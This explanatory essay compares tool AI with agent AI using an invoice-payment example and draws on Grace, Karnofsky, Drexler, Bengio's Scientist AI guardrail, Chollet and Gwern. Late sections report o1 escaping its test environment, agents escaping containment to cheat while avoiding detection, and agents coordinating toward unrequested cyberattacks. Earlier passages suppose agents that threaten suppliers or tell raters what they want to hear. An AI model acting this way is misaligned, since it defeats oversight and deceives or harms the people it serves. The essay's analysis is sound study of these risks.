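With tool AI, a language model reads the invoice, whatever its layout, compares it with the contract, finds that the supplier has charged for delivery twice and recommends paying $180 less. A clerk reads the recommendation and decides what to pay.

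With an agent, the company just gives instructions to keep suppliers paid and collect discounts for early payment. The agent writes to the supplier about the double charge, sends a reminder two days later, and delays a different payment so that the account doesn't run out of money, all without being told to take those particular steps.

The same language model could do the thinking for both the clerk and the agent, so better thinking isn't enough to turn a tool into an agent. Taking action isn't enough either, since the script moves money without anyone's approval and still isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of things it can do. The clerk's role also varies by degree. A clerk who approves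 500 recommendations an hour isn't deciding much, so the company then has something close to an agent, even though a person still approves each action.

### Cheap thought and "new guys"

In her essay of 25 April 2026, Grace distinguishes thinking from goals. She asks why AI is more worrying than earlier technologies and answers that two large changes are coming at once.

One of the changes Grace discusses is a large supply of cheap cognitive labor. Until recently, useful thinking came from human brains, and their number can't be increased quickly. A larger population supplies more thought but also needs more, and better concepts and tools still need someone's brain to use them. Grace compares AI to the change from gathering wild plants to growing them, and she worries about who will control the new supply of thinking. Everyone is born with one brain, and although most people sell much of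 its thinking, they keep some for following politics, negotiating and looking after their own interests. That gets harder if whoever is trying to manipulate them can buy vastly more thinking than they have.

The other change is the arrival of new agents, which Grace informally calls "new guys". Until now, people could only create a strategically important agent by having a child. (Grace counts dogs as agents too, but they command too little cognitive labor to change much for humans.) AI agents can multiply far faster, and nobody knows very well what their values are or what they would do if people couldn't stop them.

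Grace accepts that thinking can happen without an agent. She writes that various tools "effectively think" but probably have no agenda and can't act independently. She expects people to build agents anyway, because an agent is worth much more than a set of tools that a person has to use. She thinks that probably none of these changes would threaten extinction alone, and that more cognitive labor by itself "seems actively great." She worries about the combination, in which most of the new thinking ends up under the control of new agents whose values don't suit a good human future.

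The essay does little to show that having many agents would put agents in control. A company's invoice agent does a lot of thinking, but the company may direct nearly all of it, more completely than an employer directs a clerk, who can daydream or look for another job. The thinking belongs to the agent in Grace's sense only if the agent can use it for its own purposes. Whether agents can do that depends on how well people shape and supervise them. Having many agents makes supervision harder, but doesn't mean it will fail.

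The 2020 post and the 2026 essay both separate thinking from the person who usually does it. In the post, metal and clever shapes make the thinking unnecessary, whereas in the essay machines do so much thinking that thought becomes an industrial product. The essay's "tools" are therefore very different from toasters, since they belong to a world with brain-like computers, which the post set aside. Grace doesn't refer to the post in the essay, and says she had already covered the essay's ideas in a 2023 talk, so it is safer to read them as separate pieces on related subjects.

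### Could people do without agents?

Holden Karnofsky made an influential case for tools in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

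Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build only the first. Karnofsky thought advanced AI should be pictured as a tool by default, since practically all software in 2012 could run as one.

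Karnofsky wanted a tool rather than an agent because he put the chance of a disastrous outcome from an agent above 90%, even if its designers had done their best to give it good goals and a hundred brilliant people had checked their work. Some people objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that it could recommend gathering the data and explain why. Others objected that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

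Language models fit this picture only in part. Programmers can't find a list of scored actions inside one, but a company can still separate advice from action by asking a model for a recommendation without giving it the bank password. However, Karnofsky trusted Google Maps because nothing in its design would cause it to mislead anyone. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers train general-purpose AI partly to give answers that human raters will like, and a model trained that way could learn to write the recommendation a clerk is most likely to approve.

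In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how companies develop AI. He expected AI to automate more and more of AI research, and so to provide an ever wider range of services, including the development of new ones. Together these services, which he called comprehensive AI services, would be as capable as a single superintelligent agent. Translation is his example of a service that could be superhuman and still safe. An AI translator could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but would use it only to turn one text into another.

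For invoices, this might mean that one service reads them, another looks for fraud and another sends payments, while a development service builds a new reader when the old one fails. This resembles the systems from 2025 and 2026 in which a model writes a program that then runs without the model. Drexler treats coordinating the other services as one more service, but if that service runs the accounts for months without anybody telling it what to do next, it is hard to say why it isn't an agent.

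Drexler's position is more guarded than his section title "AGI agents offer no compelling value" suggests. He was writing about agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and he counted stable agents with limited tasks among the useful services. Widespread use of ordinary agents that handle invoices would therefore not refute him. He saw no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and thought people would probably build the dangerous kind unless somebody prevented it.

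In the most recent and most technical of these proposals, Bengio and colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by giving probabilities based on those theories. An election forecast may change the result, and a system rewarded for being right could learn to make its predictions come true. To keep the system from developing goals, they would use a training objective that doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. The system could also make its forecasts about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

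Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help scientists, to help build smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action, such as sending money to a fraudster, would do harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. They also explain that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. Any competent programmer could write that loop, so keeping a Scientist AI from becoming an agent would depend on security and law as well as on its training.

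Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from donors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that the system would be accurate and safe under certain assumptions about the engineering, and discusses what a concrete design would require. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that such a predictor needs independent verification and operational controls. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million, as Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026*. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used to monitor other companies' AI. The first use of the leading attempt at powerful AI without agency will therefore be to make agents safer to use.

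### Automation, assistance and autonomy

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, divides AI differently in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*. "Cognitive automation" is his term for software that encodes human skills and ideas and uses them to do human tasks. "Cognitive assistance" is the same technology used to help a person think. "Cognitive autonomy" would mean artificial minds that set their own goals, adapt to things their makers never foresaw, and exist for their own sake. He put almost all existing AI under automation and called autonomy science fiction for the foreseeable future.

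Chollet's essay seems to date from 2022 or 2023, since it describes Cruise's driverless taxis as a private trial in San Francisco. Parts of it have held up better than others. Chollet wrote that AI solves problems that people can define very narrowly or illustrate with many examples, and that it can't adapt to situations its creators hadn't planned for. But in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to a Millennium Prize problem. People could define that problem precisely, but they had no worked solution to show the machine.

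Chollet's "autonomy" combines coping with novelty, choosing one's own goals and living independently of people. Machines have become much better at coping with novelty, but that doesn't mean they have acquired the other two. Chollet would then be wrong about what AI can handle but still right that nobody has built a mind that exists for its own sake.

### Why agents might win anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued since 2016 that people won't stick to tool AIs. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives one argument from economics and another from intelligence.

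The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how much anyone gains by speeding up the rest. If a person accounts for a share *p* of the time and a machine does everything else *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*p*. Say that an invoice takes a clerk nine minutes to read and check and one minute to decide on. Even an infinitely fast model that does the reading and checking can make the process only ten times faster, and to go further the company has to remove the clerk.

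People may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, such as clicking the wrong square. Gwern expects the same elsewhere, with supervisors losing the skill to check what they approve. He accepts that law and fear of disaster may slow the change, but doesn't think they will remove the pressure.

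The pressure grows with volume. A company with 2,000 invoices a year would save about 33 hours of a clerk's time by dropping the final minute, and might choose to pay for those hours so that a person looks at each payment. With a million invoices, it would save nearly 17,000 hours. In high-frequency trading, Gwern's example, a human in the loop can make the business impossible.

He also argues that agents will think better. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up will outperform one that can't, just as a medical trial that can stop early often needs fewer patients. He adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

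This supports less than it seems to, because many of Gwern's "actions" take place inside the computation, such as a network concentrating on one part of a picture. These actions improve a model's thinking, but a model can decide to reread the second page of an invoice without having any goal for the company's money. Some of the others, such as running experiments, do affect the outside world. Good thinking may require many small choices but no lasting goals.

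*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a piece from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger of superhuman AI, makes the stronger claim that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That is more than an ordinary tool does, but o1 was finding an unexpected way to do its assigned task, so the example is better evidence of resourcefulness than of a goal that would persist after the task was done.

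### Is there a pressure toward goals?

Some researchers expect goals to become better defined over time because of "coherence arguments", which hold that an agent does best by assigning consistent values to outcomes and maximizing their expected sum. For example, somebody who prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with.

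The AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected that these arguments predict nothing, because any behavior maximizes something. A creature that twitches on the ground might value exactly that series of twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out, and that what goes on inside the creature matters. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. If the assistant wanted exactly that sequence, it has nothing to fix, but if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has wasted a dollar a week on classes the owner can't attend.

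The assistant might notice this and change, its makers might correct it, or a less wasteful assistant might replace it. Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system pursue its goals more forcefully, because it stops working against itself. But she doesn't claim that they make advanced AI goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. A system with no preferences may not be subject to it, though its owners would still have reason to fix whatever wastes their money.

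Grace (2022) develops these doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The classic fear is about a system that always does whatever maximizes some quantity, and so has a reason to seek control of everything. No real system can do all the calculation this requires, so Grace calls real goal-seekers "pseudo-agents" and places them along a range. The range runs from a thermostat, to one that also opens windows, to, much further along, one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She thinks a system made of a huge number of if-then reflexes could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.

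Buyers may not want the most agentic systems. Grace accepts that goals are valuable, because a system that pursues them takes over deciding what to do as well as doing it. But a company that wants its invoices paid doesn't want an agent that threatens suppliers to get better discounts, and employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. So the market might settle on a moderate amount of agency. She adds that this would probably still be more than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

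### Agents in 2026

Grace also described what the world might look like if the pressures toward agency were weak. Demand would be mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E that turn an input into an output, companies would have no trouble making AI without agency, and training would never produce an agent unexpectedly. Demand has not matched that description. By April 2026 Grace saw people "scrambling to turn AI into guy-format", and several of that year's experiments on fixed tools started from a model that works through websites or office software step by step. Karnofsky's default picture has also held up badly, and Gwern seems to have been right, in the economic half of the argument, about what people would try to build.

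The same experiments also give some evidence against the need for agents. Fixed programs handled repeated office requests more reliably than a model that worked out its steps afresh each time, and people still did much of the directing. For routine work, a business may want an agent only until it has a program to replace it, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to Gwern's. But the experiments tested research systems on chosen tasks, so they can't show what share of ordinary AI work agents do or how often people check it.

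The evidence about goals is more worrying and harder to interpret. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September 2026), Bengio described incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. Agents also coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The cheating could come from an agent pursuing a narrow goal too hard, like the invoice agent that threatens suppliers. The coordination is harder to reconcile with Grace's harmless pseudo-agents, which keep to the kind of behavior people designed them for.

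Even so, an agent can launch an attack nobody asked for without having a stable aim of its own. It might have got the idea from another agent, or thought the attack would help with its assigned task. The evidence for a stable aim would be stronger if the agent pursued the same unrequested aim across unrelated jobs, even when this meant failing at them. We can't tell from sales whether agents have such aims, because a company that buys an agent to pay invoices on time may never learn whether it has other aims.
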